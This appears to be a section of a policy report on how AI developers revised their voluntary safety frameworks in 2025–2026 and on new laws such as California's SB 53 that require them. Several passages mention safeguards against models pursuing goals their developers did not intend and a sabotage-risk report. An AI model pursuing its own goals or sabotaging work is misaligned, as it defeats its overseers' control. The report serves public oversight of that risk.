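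Anthropic would still delay development and release in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, it would wait until it could make the argument or had lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models were handling them safely, it would wait until its safeguards matched theirs. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information.

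Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is that if one careful developer paused, less careful rivals would set the pace and that developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

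Gallagher quotes another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown, so Anthropic had a motive to find that its models had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result.

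A safety threshold offers little protection if a company removes it as its models get close. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 of its framework and kept only a higher one. It had, however, voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which met part of what the threshold would have required.

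The sharpest objection is that Anthropic gave up the one promise that could have made it stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He would rather Anthropic drop the commitments openly than break them silently later. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), expected people to be upset, but replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had explicitly said it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

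In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a GovAI article, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning because it would have been costly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and proceeds anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

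They were still fairly positive overall. In their view, dropping the promise openly was the best of Anthropic's three options, the others being to keep it and fall behind or to keep it and use the footnote to escape. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also noted that it lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they welcomed the policy's new public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and its new risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover all public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk.

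The argument from honesty is a convincing defence of how Anthropic made the change, but the policy still conflicts with paragraph IV, which has no exception for what competitors do. In February 2025 Anthropic had fulfilled most of that paragraph. Under version 3.0, it fulfils the paragraph only when it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful. The risk reports, however, are a real improvement on paragraph VII, under which companies report publicly on how they implement their promises.

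Even here the disclosure was incomplete. Anthropic explained the revision in more than 14,000 words, and Zhu counts the removal of the pause as announced. But Anthropic didn't mention that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five other revisions, but not for this one, which was its largest.

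Anthropic has made four smaller revisions since. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but did not promise to. In version 3.2, it gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. METR lists version 3.4, from July 2026, as the current policy.

### Changes at the other companies

OpenAI had been one of only two companies whose wording clearly fulfilled paragraph IV. In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It announced this change, but not a footnote in which it wrote that models derived from a model below its "high" threshold, for example by compressing it, would ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

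In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and uses the European code's term "systemic risk". The company also introduced new safety rules in autumn 2026, which Zhu's figures don't include. It is unconfirmed how much these rules changed the framework itself.

In February 2026, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute over the wording of its safety framework. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher reports that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators found the wording clear. There was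 no independent body to settle the dispute before the release.

Version 3.0 of Google's framework, from September 2025, removed one of the few thresholds that an outsider could have measured. The threshold had been AI progress at about twice its earlier rate, but the new version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", although Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Google also began to allow release decisions to take into account how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models. With this change, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had provisions that depend on what their rivals do.

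By contrast, version 3.1, from April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. On the strict reading, Google identified eight of the ten improvements but none of the six weakenings.

Google also faced a complaint about compliance. It promises to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied to the update, then added that it had run further tests before launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects that the update was already running on this newer model, but that is an inference.

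Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, added 57 commitments and removed far fewer. The change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it sounds, because Meta already planned under the old version to add mitigations until the risk fell to moderate. Meta now asks for strong additional evidence that the mitigations will withstand deliberate attacks.

In July 2026 Naver dropped the most distinctive part of its framework, its schedule of testing every three months, which SaferAI had scored highly. It replaced the schedule with assessments before and after launch that depend on a system's context, use and impact, and announced the change in a press release.

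Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not issued new versions of their frameworks by September 2026. Models had improved greatly since early 2025, so companies that never revisit their thresholds are unlikely to have kept up with the risks, although an old framework may still be a good one.

### From promise to legal duty

In July 2026, Axios wrote that the latest AI Safety Index suggested the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The index had found that leading companies had weakened key commitments. Parts of a replacement did exist by then, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), both of which METR had cited in December 2025.

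| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that signed the code and provide general-purpose models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Main duty | Maintain a safety and security framework and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it |
| When the framework changes | Send the update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why it changed | Publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of a material change |
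| Regular review | At least every twelve months | At least once a year |
| Timing | Code final since July 2025; EU enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

SB 53 comes closer to the Seoul promise because it requires developers to publish their frameworks. The requirement covers large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million in the previous year. The European code applies at a lower computing threshold, since EU law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, but signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but can show this in another way.

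Unlike the Seoul commitments, these laws can penalize a company for breaking its own framework. California's penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

In all three places, the company still writes most of the rules against which regulators will judge it. Gallagher argues that this encourages companies to promise less, citing Anthropic as the main example. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding mitigations. Anthropic is therefore legally bound by the vaguer of its two policies. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy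 focused on its most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. That is a sensible way to organise documents, but a regulator may be unable to enforce the company's most demanding promises as a result.

A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stricter promise. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it changed its review schedule to align with regulatory obligations. Both sets of rules require only one review a year, whereas Microsoft had promised two.

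The laws have not yet made revisions easier to follow. On the strict reading, 60 per cent of changes were silent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. The sample is too small to show that the law made anything worse. Zhu's explanation is that both sets of rules let a company justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Publishing a marked-up copy would meet most of this requirement with little effort, although it wouldn't show which edits matter.

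By September 2026, the laws had not added any company to the list of twelve, perhaps because the companies that never published a framework fall below California's thresholds.

The American requirement may not last either. On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. In September 2026, Zhu described the California law as still in force.
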